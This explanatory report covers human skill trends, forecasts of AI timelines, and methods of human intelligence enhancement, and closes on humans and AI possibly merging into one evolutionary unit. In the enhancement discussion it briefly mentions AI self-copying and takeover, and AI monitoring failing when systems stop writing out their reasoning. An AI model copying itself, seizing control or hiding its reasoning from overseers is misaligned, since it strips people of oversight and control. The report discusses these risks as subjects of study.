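The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* (2026) covers the first round of PISA tests since ChatGPT's release. These pupils were 12 or 13 when ChatGPT came out, so many had used it for schoolwork, but a change in their scores does not by itself show AI's effect. If reading scores had kept falling at the pace they did between 2018 and 2022, they would have dropped another 7 or 8 points by 2025 even without AI. Researchers would have to look for a departure from that trend, then rule out phones, disrupted schooling and changes in who sat the test as causes.

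Adults have not done much better. The OECD's latest Survey of Adult Skills tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies in 2022 and 2023. Compared with about a decade earlier, literacy had risen significantly in only two countries, Finland and Denmark, and stagnated or fallen in most of the others. Numeracy improved in more places. This survey, too, took place when chatbots were only beginning to spread, so it measures adults' skills before most of them used AI.

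IQ scores cover a longer period, but publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they update a test, so a change shows up only when people from different generations take comparable versions. In 2015, the psychologists Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek pooled results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found that scores had risen by nearly three points a decade over the previous century. Researchers call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it. Better nutrition and more schooling are among the likely causes. Researchers dispute how much general intelligence improved, because gains differed greatly between kinds of question.

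In some countries the rise then reversed. In 2018, the economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg reported that scores among Norwegian military conscripts rose for men born from 1962 until about 1975, then fell for those born later. The same pattern appeared among brothers, so the cause must have been a change in the environment rather than in the population's genes. In 2023, Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues reported that in a large online sample of American adults, scores for verbal and abstract reasoning fell between 2006 and 2018, while scores for mentally rotating objects rose. The participants were volunteers, and the kind of person who volunteers may have changed.

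All these declines began before modern chatbots, but they show that average unaided ability can move in either direction within a generation, so AI could plausibly move it too. The changes are small compared with those in AI. The Flynn effect usually raised scores by three IQ points a decade, which is a fifth of a standard deviation.

### Why no single scale covers both

No one has a common scale on which to plot these trends and show the gap widening. A time horizon is measured in human working time, PISA compares pupils with other pupils, and an IQ score gives a person's position among people of the same age.

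METR's time horizons also depend on how fast human professionals work. If every professional took 25% longer and METR timed its tasks again, a model with a 27-hour horizon would appear to have one of nearly 34 hours without having improved. Part of an apparent gain in AI would then be a loss of human skill. The effect is minor today compared with tenfold growth, but it would matter if AI progress had slowed and deskilling had spread.

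The tests also cover different people. PISA and the adult survey describe whole populations, whereas experts set the level AI has to reach in mathematics or programming. Average literacy could fall while the best researchers became more capable, or the reverse. If AI keeps beginners from learning, the average might fall first, and the ability of experts only decades later, when today's experts retire.

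METR's method tests people and AI on the same tasks, and researchers could repeat it with new groups of unaided people every few years. At present the human times serve mainly to set the length of each task, and nobody uses them to track changes in human performance. Anyone who says how many times faster AI is progressing than people is therefore comparing measurements in different units. The evidence supports the weaker claim that nearly all the change in the gap comes from AI, because unaided human ability has lately been flat or falling on many tests while AI has improved rapidly on most of the tasks that researchers know how to check.

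### When forecasters expect AI to match experts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In its survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined strictly. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercial system must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile, as they performed in 2025, on at least 90 per cent of their economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

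The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes a condition that may not be met. Multiplying the two expert medians gives an overall chance of 40 per cent by 2050, and that chance doesn't pass 50 per cent until the late 2050s. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before several of the year's largest advances in mathematics.

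Staff at AI companies expect faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found that 91 per cent of its responding staff but 39 per cent of American adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff thought AI could do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. The survey covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary (2026), and the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

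The two groups' expectations differed, but in both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Among those who use AI at work, 59 per cent of Anthropic's staff and 26 per cent of the public said it cut the time for some tasks to a quarter or less. The staff see stronger models earlier, and much of their work is the kind AI does best, so they may be better informed about software and too confident about everything else. They also chose to work at an AI company, and they gain if it succeeds.

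Early in the year the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

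The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

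| Forecaster | What AI would have to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, within a cost limit | 2050, if this century |
| Its superforecasters | The same | 2047, if this century |
| Anthropic's staff | Be capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 91 per cent expect it by 2030 |
| American adults | The same | 39 per cent expect it by 2030 |
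| Patel | Match the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Automate all work | Median of 2040 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Replace the best human AI researchers | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 |

### Different milestones, and a real disagreement

Some of these forecasts are compatible. AI could make a Nobel-level discovery in chemistry by 2030 and still fall short of good lawyers, managers and teachers in 2045. The discovery requires exceptional ability in only one area, while the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone is not met if AI falls short in even one non-physical occupation. An AI researcher that could replace every human one in 2027 would not have to be good at anything else.

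The forecasters' different milestones can't fully explain their disagreement. Beating top experts at virtually all tasks is at least as hard as beating 90th-percentile professionals at most of theirs. Yet Lifland and colleagues give the harder milestone a 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028, while the median expert on the panel gave the easier one only a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Patel also expects a harder milestone about 20 years before the panel's median date for an easier one. The cost limit might explain a few years of that gap, but hardly two decades.

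Most of the rest comes from how much people expect AI to speed up its own development. In November METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had unusual access to the company. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, and name METR's report as the biggest reason they changed their view.

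Two people can agree on how capable AI is today and how far it has to go, yet their forecasts can differ by years if only one of them expects the loop to strengthen. Suppose AI needs ten more years of progress at the old rate to match experts in every field. If progress is 1.7 times as fast and the speed-up never grows, that takes just under six years. If the speed-up starts at 1.7 times and doubles every year, it takes about two years and four months.

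The loop might not strengthen, because AI researchers need chips to run experiments and better ideas do not immediately produce more chips. Progress could also become harder as the easy improvements run out. Mowshowitz writes that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But METR says that much of the evidence it found most informative was open to several interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of that evidence, so outsiders can't check the finding that has changed some forecasts the most.

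A fast loop inside AI companies would not necessarily make AI good at every job either. Naam's figures suggest that performance on real research tasks lags far behind the benchmarks and is catching up slowly. People who expect long timelines often think that the last tenth of a job, with its missing context and unclear goals, takes most of the time to automate. Others, who expect short timelines, reply that a superhuman AI researcher could work on that problem. The disagreement is unsettled because no company has yet had such a researcher.

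### How past forecasts have done

Recent forecasts of AI performance on specific tests have mostly been too cautious. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and experts in the field put it at 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, as the institute later pointed out.

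The institute asked its newer panel for the longest horizon at 80 per cent success that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. The median expert expected the 80 per cent horizon to reach eight hours in 2030. Going from the Mythos figure to eight hours would take about five months if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, or about ten at the older rate of one doubling every seven months. Progress would have to slow dramatically for the 2030 forecast to be right.

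In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50 per cent horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the first forecast and far below the second. The figure may not be comparable with the forecasts, since METR had changed its tasks by then and companies hold stronger models that they haven't released. Still, the Opus 4.6 estimate was a single measurement with a range of 5 to 66 hours, which was weak evidence for quadrupling a forecast.

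Lifland and colleagues were also surprised. Less than three months before METR's assessment of Anthropic, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. They are still unsure why the model underestimated the speed-up. This is a reason to distrust the old model, and some reason for caution about new forecasts that depend partly on the same model, refitted to one uncertain estimate.

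Broad predictions have more often set dates that were too early. Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023 without it, though his outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed. AI can pass a test years before it changes an occupation, so the same forecaster may predict the first too late and the second too early. The record supports shorter timelines for tasks that software can grade, but is less useful for predicting when AI will match people across whole jobs.

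Forecasters are changing their minds, mostly by small amounts. In 2025 and 2026, the institute asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### What forecasters have asked about people

Almost all of these questions concern what AI will be able to do, but in its 2026 survey the institute also asked whether AI would make Americans better or worse at four things over the next 20 years. Among experts, 72.7 per cent expected people to get better at solving problems, as did 69.8 per cent of superforecasters and 48.6 per cent of the public. Experts were also more optimistic than the public about making difficult decisions, with 58.3 per cent expecting improvement compared with 36.9 per cent of the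 public. Another 39 per cent of the public thought people would get worse at it.

Experts were much more pessimistic about personal relationships, with 68.4 per cent expecting people to become worse at forming meaningful ones. A similar share of the public agreed, but only 50.9 per cent of superforecasters did.

None of these questions separates what people can do with AI from what they can do without it. Someone who expects AI to find every answer could say that people will get better at solving problems, and so could someone who expects AI to teach people to think. In the bookkeeper's case, the first person would be counting the 95 errors that the bookkeeper and the AI catch together, and the second would be counting the 50 that the bookkeeper catches alone. The public's doubts may be partly about what people will be able to do without AI, though the survey can't show this.

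The institute's definition of AGI also measures AI against professionals as they performed in 2025. This fixed standard keeps the question clear, but it means the forecast does not cover how the gap between AI and professionals will change. If professionals lost half their skill by 2040, or doubled it, the date for AGI would stay the same. Forecasting the gap would also require predicting how well professionals in 2040 will perform the same tasks without AI, and when any enhancement that might raise their performance will arrive. Forecasters have so far treated enhancement as a separate subject.

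## Can human intelligence be raised fast enough to keep pace?

People have proposed four main ways to raise human intelligence: choosing among embryos, editing the genes of future children, editing genes in adult brains, and connecting brains to computers. Parents can already buy embryo selection, which probably adds a few IQ points. Nobody has shown that any of the others makes a healthy person more intelligent.

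Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who researches and promotes such methods, has a much higher goal, which is to create many people whose cognitive ability is 105 IQ points, or seven standard deviations, above average. Only about one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, and far fewer than a trillion people have ever lived. Benson-Tilsen sets the target so high because people alive today seem unlikely to work out how to make AGI safe in the time available. IQ captures only part of the ability needed for this problem, but it is easier to measure than wisdom or creativity, and therefore easier to raise.

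### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Researchers estimate those effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. Parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score.

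The expected gain over choosing at random is

gain = *i* × *r* × *s*,

where *i* is how far the best embryo's score stands above the average of the batch, in standard deviations, *r* is the correlation between score and IQ among siblings, and *s* is the spread of IQ among siblings. For the best of ten embryos, *i* is 1.54. The spread is about 10.6 points, less than the 15 points in the whole population, because siblings resemble each other. If *r* is 0.3, the gain is 1.54 × 0.3 × 10.6, or about 5 points. That is a twentieth of what Benson-Tilsen wants.

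A sceptical analysis, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, estimated that choosing among ten embryos would gain 6 IQ points even with the best possible polygenic score. The scores available at publication would have given less than 4. For comparison, it reported that one person's results on two IQ tests taken 30 days apart differ by 8 points on average.

That ceiling may have been too low. The developers of a newer commercial score tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large medical database. Within families, the equivalent of *r* was 0.36 on a short test of 13 questions. It rose to about 0.45 when they corrected for the test's unreliability and combined the result with a smaller American sample. Correcting for unreliability is reasonable, since parents care about a child's ability rather than the result of one short test. But the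 developers kept details of their method secret, so outsiders can't verify the score's accuracy, and one of the journal's three reviewers wanted the paper rejected for that reason. The score's effect was also weaker in people without European ancestry, at about 66 per cent of its usual size among African Americans and 59 per cent among East Asian Americans.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain if *r* is 0.3 | Gain if *r* is 0.45 |
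|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 5 points | 7 points |
| 20 | 6 points | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 10 points | 15 points |

Better polygenic scores improve embryo selection more than extra embryos do. Most couples are unlikely to have even ten healthy embryos, and the highest-scoring one may not lead to a birth.

Companies can make the gain sound larger by comparing the best embryo with the worst. The American start-up Nucleus Genomics projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026). If that is the gap between the highest and lowest predicted scores, the expected gain over a random choice is half that, about 7 points.

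The geneticist Porneso (2026) reports in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that professional organisations have begun to call this kind of selection premature and reckless, and that scientists are divided. Live Science (2026) points out that companies have no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before they sell it, and that they seldom face consequences for misleading advertisements.

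A small average gain could still matter for research, which depends heavily on exceptional people. If every child gained 5 IQ points and the spread stayed the same, the share of people scoring above 145 would nearly triple, from 0.13 to 0.38 per cent. But if parents used selection for only one birth in a hundred, the number of such people would rise by about 2 per cent.

### Editing and repeated selection

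Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, or of the cells that become eggs or sperm, so that the child and its descendants inherit the change. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a court later sent him to prison. He had targeted a single gene, whereas intelligence depends on thousands of variants, nearly all with tiny effects. If each edit added a tenth of an IQ point, a gain of 50 points would take 500 edits, each with some risk of damaging DNA elsewhere.

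The alternative is to repeat selection many times before any child is born. A laboratory would turn stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine them into embryos, choose the best, take stem cells from those and start again. Each round reshuffles the genes, producing new combinations to select from. Benson-Tilsen estimates that this process could raise the score by ten standard deviations in a few months, for roughly $100,000. Since the score captures only part of what affects IQ, IQ would rise by about a third as many standard deviations, or some 50 points.

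That is half the target, and it assumes that the effects of genes keep adding up far beyond the observed range. The method doesn't exist yet. The AI researcher Millidge (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, notes that scientists have made working eggs and sperm from stem cells in mice but not in humans. Benson-Tilsen thinks the main obstacle is giving the cells the right chemical marks. These marks control which genes are active, and an embryo can't develop normally without them.

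### Editing genes in adult brains

In principle, doctors could deliver the same helpful variants to adults' brain cells, which would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. They would have to get editing molecules past the barrier that keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain, and reach billions of cells without provoking the immune system. These genes also have much of their effect early in life, while the brain is forming. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for the gain from adult editing is two or three standard deviations, and no one has tried to raise intelligence this way.

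In an *FAQ* on whether AGI is coming too soon for enhancement to help, Benson-Tilsen argues that methods for adults may also take decades to develop. Researchers can learn which genes go with high intelligence by studying millions of people who already exist, but they have no comparable record of what happens when someone changes an adult brain. A researcher who treated one volunteer might wait a year for a single result, and the volunteer's test scores could improve through practice alone. Tests on animals can show whether a treatment is safe, but they don't reliably show whether it would make a person better at mathematics.

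### Connecting brains to computers

Brain-computer interfaces already help people with severe paralysis. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, a 2026 essay on medical implants, describes a system by Willett and colleagues that recorded from 192 channels in the parts of the brain that control speech. Software converted the signals into sentences at 62 words a minute, with about 24 per cent of the words wrong. The essay compares this to mending a broken wire, because the patient already knows what to say and the implant only transmits it.

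The companies with larger ambitions are still at an early stage. Elon Musk's Neuralink implanted its first device in a person in January 2024. The device has about 1,000 electrodes and lets people with paralysis control a computer. Neuralink reported 21 trial participants by January 2026. That same month Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, announced about $250 million in funding, partly from OpenAI. It hopes to communicate with neurons through ultrasound and specially designed molecules, without putting electrodes into brain tissue. Neither company has shown that its technology makes anyone more intelligent.

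A faster connection may not help much if the brain is the slow part. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice. For example, a fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. The senses take in about a billion bits a second, but people seem to think and act on very little of it. By the same reckoning, the implant's 62 words a minute is about 5 bits a second before counting errors, which is slower than a fast typist.

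Neuroscientists who dispute the estimate say it leaves out the rapid, unconscious control of movement. It also measures a person's output, not the communication between brain regions, which an interface might improve directly. Benson-Tilsen points out that long-distance wiring takes up about half of the human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's, so the benefits of such connections seem to have outweighed their drawbacks during human evolution. Adding more of them artificially might therefore make people better at solving problems. Benson-Tilsen guesses that this would require more than a million connections. Current implants have fewer than 10,000, and electrodes tend to kill the neurons around them.

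Another reply is that a few bits can be very useful. Ten bits are enough to pick one item out of a thousand, so a person who could call up the right fact or calculation at the right moment might not need a fast connection. But a phone or smart glasses could provide much of this benefit without surgery.

### A child conceived in 2027

A child conceived in 2027 would be about 22 in 2050, roughly the age at which a talented person starts doing research. That child could benefit only from today's embryo selection. Millidge expects stronger methods to make a large difference in 40 to 50 years at the earliest, allowing 15 to 30 years to develop the technology and at least 20 for the first children to grow up.

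The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey would expect the child to reach research age before AGI arrives, while Lifland and colleagues would think this very unlikely unless governments or companies slow AI down. Benson-Tilsen concedes that enhancing future children is almost totally useless if AGI comes within 15 years, but sees no good reason to be confident that it will. Benson-Tilsen argues that today's AI systems get most of their ability from copying what people have written and are still poor at forming new concepts. This argument looks less convincing now that AI systems have begun solving major open problems in mathematics.

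Even so, no one can be certain when AGI will arrive, and Benson-Tilsen argues that a modest chance of a long wait is enough to justify the work. The table is based on the assumption that AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived. It gives the probability that AGI is at least 23 years away, which takes the child to 2050, and the probability that it arrives between 40 and 50 years from now. Benson-Tilsen uses the second probability to measure how much it would help to have strong enhancement ready in 40 years instead of 50.

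| Yearly chance of AGI | Chance of having 23 years | Chance that AGI arrives between years 40 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 31 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 9 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 0.6 per cent | 0.01 per cent |

Benson-Tilsen counts all of the last column as a reduction in extinction risk. This assumes that AGI would otherwise kill everyone and that enhanced people would certainly prevent it. If AGI would be catastrophic in half of cases, and enhanced people would avert half of those catastrophes, the benefit falls to about 1.3 percentage points in the first row and a quarter of a point in the second. Either would still be a large benefit for a project costing millions, or even billions, of dollars. In the third row, the benefit is close to zero.

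Assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI may understate the odds of a long wait. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2040, the most likely reason is an obstacle that forecasters missed, so the yearly chance after that should be lower. Suppose AGI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving by 2040, and a 3 per cent chance in each later year if it hasn't arrived yet. The chance that it still hasn't arrived by 2050 is then about 15 per cent. It would be only 6 per cent with a constant yearly chance that also gives 80 per cent by 2040.

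Very few people work on enhancement, so another researcher or another million dollars may make more difference there than in AI safety. Benson-Tilsen asks whether someone would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to speed up enhancement. Funding is also small. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival, held a grant round in 2026 for "Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment" worth $2 million to $4 million. Benson-Tilsen was one of its advisers.

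A pause in AI development would allow more time for human enhancement, which is why proposals such as McCoy's combine the two. A pause that produced no lasting solution would only delay the problem. If enhancement is the only such solution, having it a year sooner is worth as much as making the pause a year longer.

None of this would let people improve as fast as AI. A gain of 50 IQ points would arrive once in a generation, while AI systems improve every few months. In a 2023 discussion of the essay *We have to Upgrade*, one commenter predicted that enhanced people could keep up with AGI for no more than a few weeks or months. On this view, the benefit would have to come from better early decisions, such as how to build the first AGI safely. The essay, which argued for brain-computer interfaces, estimated that people needed about 15 years to upgrade themselves but had about six before they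 lost control.

### Could AI speed up the biology?

AI could shorten some of these steps. It already decodes brain signals, and it might improve polygenic scores or design more accurate editing molecules. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for shutting down advanced AI development, but *Why would making humans smarter help?*, in the book's online supplement, suggests that carefully targeted biotech AI might help. The supplement describes it as very uncertain whether the plan would work.

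AI can't make children grow up faster. If it made research ten times as fast, Millidge's 15 to 30 years would shrink to between 1.5 and 3, but with 20 years of childhood added, the whole process would still take more than 21 years. AI would speed up adult methods more because they don't require that 20-year wait, though it would still take months or years to see whether each treatment was safe and had worked.

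AI that could speed up biology tenfold might also be close to the AI that enhancement was meant to prepare people for. Millidge similarly argues that researchers who understood the brain well enough to redesign it could probably use that knowledge to build AGI. A program limited to biology would avoid some of this risk, but only if developers kept it limited.

### Would smarter people make AI safer?

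Benson-Tilsen's main argument for enhancement is that building AI safely depends more on new ideas than building it recklessly does. Someone can build a dangerous AI system through trial and error, but a safe one may have to work the first time, which takes a much deeper understanding. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (on human intelligence amplification and existential risk) also argues that more intelligence is probably safer, because few people think that making everyone less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level happened to be the best one. Smarter people might also cure diseases and create wealth without AGI, which would remove some of the reasons for building it.

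But smarter people might build AGI sooner. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists ways this could happen, without endorsing all of them. AI development pays well and suits people who like technical puzzles. It also offers many problems that researchers can work on in parallel, whereas safety research may depend on a few very hard ideas that have to come in order. Regulation would gain less from greater intelligence, because it depends more on persuasion and negotiation than on brilliance.

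Benson-Tilsen suggests that safety research mainly needs more people of extremely high intelligence, while AI development also benefits from people who are only somewhat more intelligent. If so, the few IQ points that embryo selection offers now would help AI development more than safety, and the larger gains that might help safety would come decades later.

A commenter on the second essay was doubtful for a different reason. The commenter argued that millions of very intelligent people are alive today and almost none work on the risk from AI, so intelligence may have little to do with choosing the right problem. Benson-Tilsen called this a good question and still expects enhancement to be valuable, but thinks that how children are raised and what society encourages them to do also matter.

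Millidge goes further and argues that highly enhanced people would be harder to align than AI. In Millidge's extreme scenario, the trillion dollars that companies might spend on data centres could instead produce 10 million enhanced people a year, at $100,000 each, and everyone else would soon depend on their decisions. Humans are known to be selfish and capable of elaborate deception, and power tends to corrupt them. Developers can pause an AI system, restore an earlier version, edit its weights and sometimes read its reasoning, but they can't do any of this to a person. Every enhanced person would also be different, so success in aligning one would not carry over to the next, and an experiment in raising better people would take 20 years. Millidge asks what anyone could decently do if a tenth of the enhanced people turned out to be brilliant sociopaths.

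*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* replies that enhanced people would start out much closer to everyone else than AI systems would. They would have human brains, grow up in families and need the same food, air and laws. Nobody could copy them in an afternoon, and no single company would own them. The change would also be slow enough for governments to respond. One commenter added that other enhanced people could deal with a few psychopaths among them, whereas a single badly made AI system might copy itself and take over.

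Much of this disagreement depends on how far and how fast enhancement goes. Millidge's argument has little force against a few thousand people with IQs around the highest seen today, because similar people already exist. But people seven standard deviations above average would be unfamiliar, and nobody knows whether the genes that made them so able would also change their values. Millidge's comparison also depends on developers being able to monitor AI reliably, which becomes harder if AI systems stop writing out their reasoning.

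### Who would get it, and what it could do to children

*Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) points out that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. At present the advantage is slight. With a gain of 5 IQ points, a child from a selected embryo would score higher than a random unselected child about 59 per cent of the time. A gain of 50 points would raise that to 99 per cent. If only the rich had access to gains that large, the gap between classes could become partly genetic and pass to the next generation.

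Benson-Tilsen expects the technology to become cheap and to spread gradually, giving governments time to make it widely available. Parents would want different things, and chance would still affect how each child turned out, so the result might be a broad range of ability rather than two castes. But the first buyers would have a generation's head start, and public funding would not be certain. Even with equal access, parents might feel they had no real choice. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, objects that screening companies push parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life.

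The children can't consent, and no one yet knows how selection will affect them. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of breast cancer scores, advises against using such screening on its own in routine care, partly because its long-term effects on children's health are unknown. Genes often affect several traits, so choosing for one can change another. The developers of the newer intelligence score checked it against 20 psychological traits, including autistic symptoms, and found mostly beneficial associations. That is some reassurance about a gain of a few points, but it doesn't show what hundreds of edits or many rounds of selection would do. A child chosen for intelligence may also grow up under heavy expectations, and the score is so imprecise that many such children will be no cleverer than average.

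Adults can consent to a brain implant, but it requires surgery and might reveal or alter what they think. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* warns that attackers could steal neural data or change how an implant stimulates the brain, and that employers or insurers might one day demand access to the data. The essay therefore supports implants for people who can't speak or move, and puts those uses ahead of enhancement. People with no other way to communicate could benefit enormously, while healthy people would take similar risks for a gain that nobody has yet demonstrated.

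## Could humans and AI become a single evolutionary unit?

Some evolutionary biologists have asked whether people and AI could become one unit of selection through a major evolutionary transition. This union would be more permanent than a brain implant, which would join one person to a machine for one lifetime. Earlier transitions joined genes into chromosomes, single cells into bodies, and insects into colonies. The origin of complex cells is the closest precedent for humans and AI because it also joined two very different partners.

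### How two microbes became one cell

About two billion years ago, life consisted of small, simple cells. Two of them, an archaeon and a bacterium, formed a partnership in which the bacterium ended up living inside the archaeon. The cells of every animal, plant and fungus descend from that pair. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy, and the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which holds nearly all the genes. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) cites as evidence that mitochondria still carry genes like those of living bacteria, while the nucleus carries genes like those of living archaea. Rao (2026) explains in *Our Eukaryotic Moment* that biologists have not settled whether the nucleus formed before or after the partnership began.

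The decisive change came when the bacterium and the archaeon began to reproduce together. While they lived apart, the bacterium could thrive even if the archaeon died out. Once every dividing cell passed on both, partners that worked badly together both left fewer descendants.

To become a single evolutionary unit, composites of humans and AI would have to differ from one another, produce new composites, and have offspring that resemble them in ways that affect how many descendants they leave. Honeybee colonies meet these conditions because they found new colonies that resemble them. A human society may expand and displace another without meeting them, which Rainey compares to grey squirrels displacing red squirrels in parts of the United Kingdom.

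If people became unable to manage without AI, that dependence alone would not make the two a single evolutionary unit, because they would also have to reproduce as a whole. Few people in a modern city could feed themselves alone, yet cities do not have offspring. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* argues that the members of human societies in general have become harder to separate, but that the societies have not become units that reproduce.

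### Handing a parent's AI to a child

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Rainey argued that the missing inheritance would be easy to supply. Suppose a woman's AI assistant has learned over twenty years which health warnings she acts on. When she has a daughter, she copies what it has learned onto a new device for the child. The new assistant adapts to the daughter as she grows up, and the daughter later passes a copy to her own children. If the assistant's advice helps the family stay healthy and raise more children, the family's genes and the assistant's habits both become more common.

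Rainey's scheme requires only a rule, such as a law that everyone must have an AI device and pass its contents to their children, so the AI never has to enter an egg or sperm cell. Families already pass on some of a device's contents when they hand down a phone with its apps and subscriptions. At first only the AI would depend completely on its human partner, but Rainey expects selection on the pairs to make people depend on the AI too, until the rule was no longer needed.

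Rainey calls such a rule a scaffold, because it holds the partners together before they have evolved a way to stay together on their own. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell tested the idea for the paper with red and green bacteria, which they grew together in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 wells closest to yellow, the colour of an even mix, and started two new wells from each, with about 100 cells per well. After 35 rounds the communities were still yellow. When they chose the wells at random instead, the faster-growing green bacteria took over completely.

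The bacteria had not evolved to keep the mix even, so how closely a new community resembled its parent depended on chance in sampling. Rainey predicted that partners under such selection would eventually evolve a more reliable kind of inheritance. *Forging an evolutionary individual from separate replicators* (2026) has since shown this happening in yeast. Researchers gave yeast cells two plasmids, small pieces of DNA that copy themselves, one carrying a red marker and the other a green one, and then selected for yellow cells. At first, the offspring of yellow cells were seldom yellow. Over 70 cycles they became reliably yellow, because the two plasmids had fused with each other and with a third that yeast naturally carries.

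So selection on a pair can produce inheritance that was absent at the start. But the experimenters selected for yellow throughout, and yeast breeds fast. Seventy human generations would take about 1,750 years, and few laws last that long.

Rainey also considered whose AI a child should inherit. People inherit mitochondria only from their mother. If both parents passed them on, different mitochondria could compete within the child, and harmful mutations could spread. Rainey therefore suspected that inheriting AI from one parent would work best. He was more worried that a government or religious group could alter the algorithms as they were copied from parent to child, to steer people towards its own goals. The companies that supplied the devices could do the same.

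### From personal devices to shared AI

Two years later, in the opinion article *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Michael Hochberg, another evolutionary biologist, argued that people and the AI spread throughout society could grow so interdependent that selection would act on them as one individual. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they see. AI already influences which partners people meet and which careers and schools are open to them, and people increasingly rely on it for memory and decisions. In a possible future, people would supply reproduction and energy while AI served as the information centre.

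In such a system, people could become subcomponents of something that AI coordinates. Hochberg calls this prospect "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and led to more complex and stable organisation. However, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), the two biologists find it hard to predict whether the change would be adaptive, and they want people to steer it to preserve human agency.

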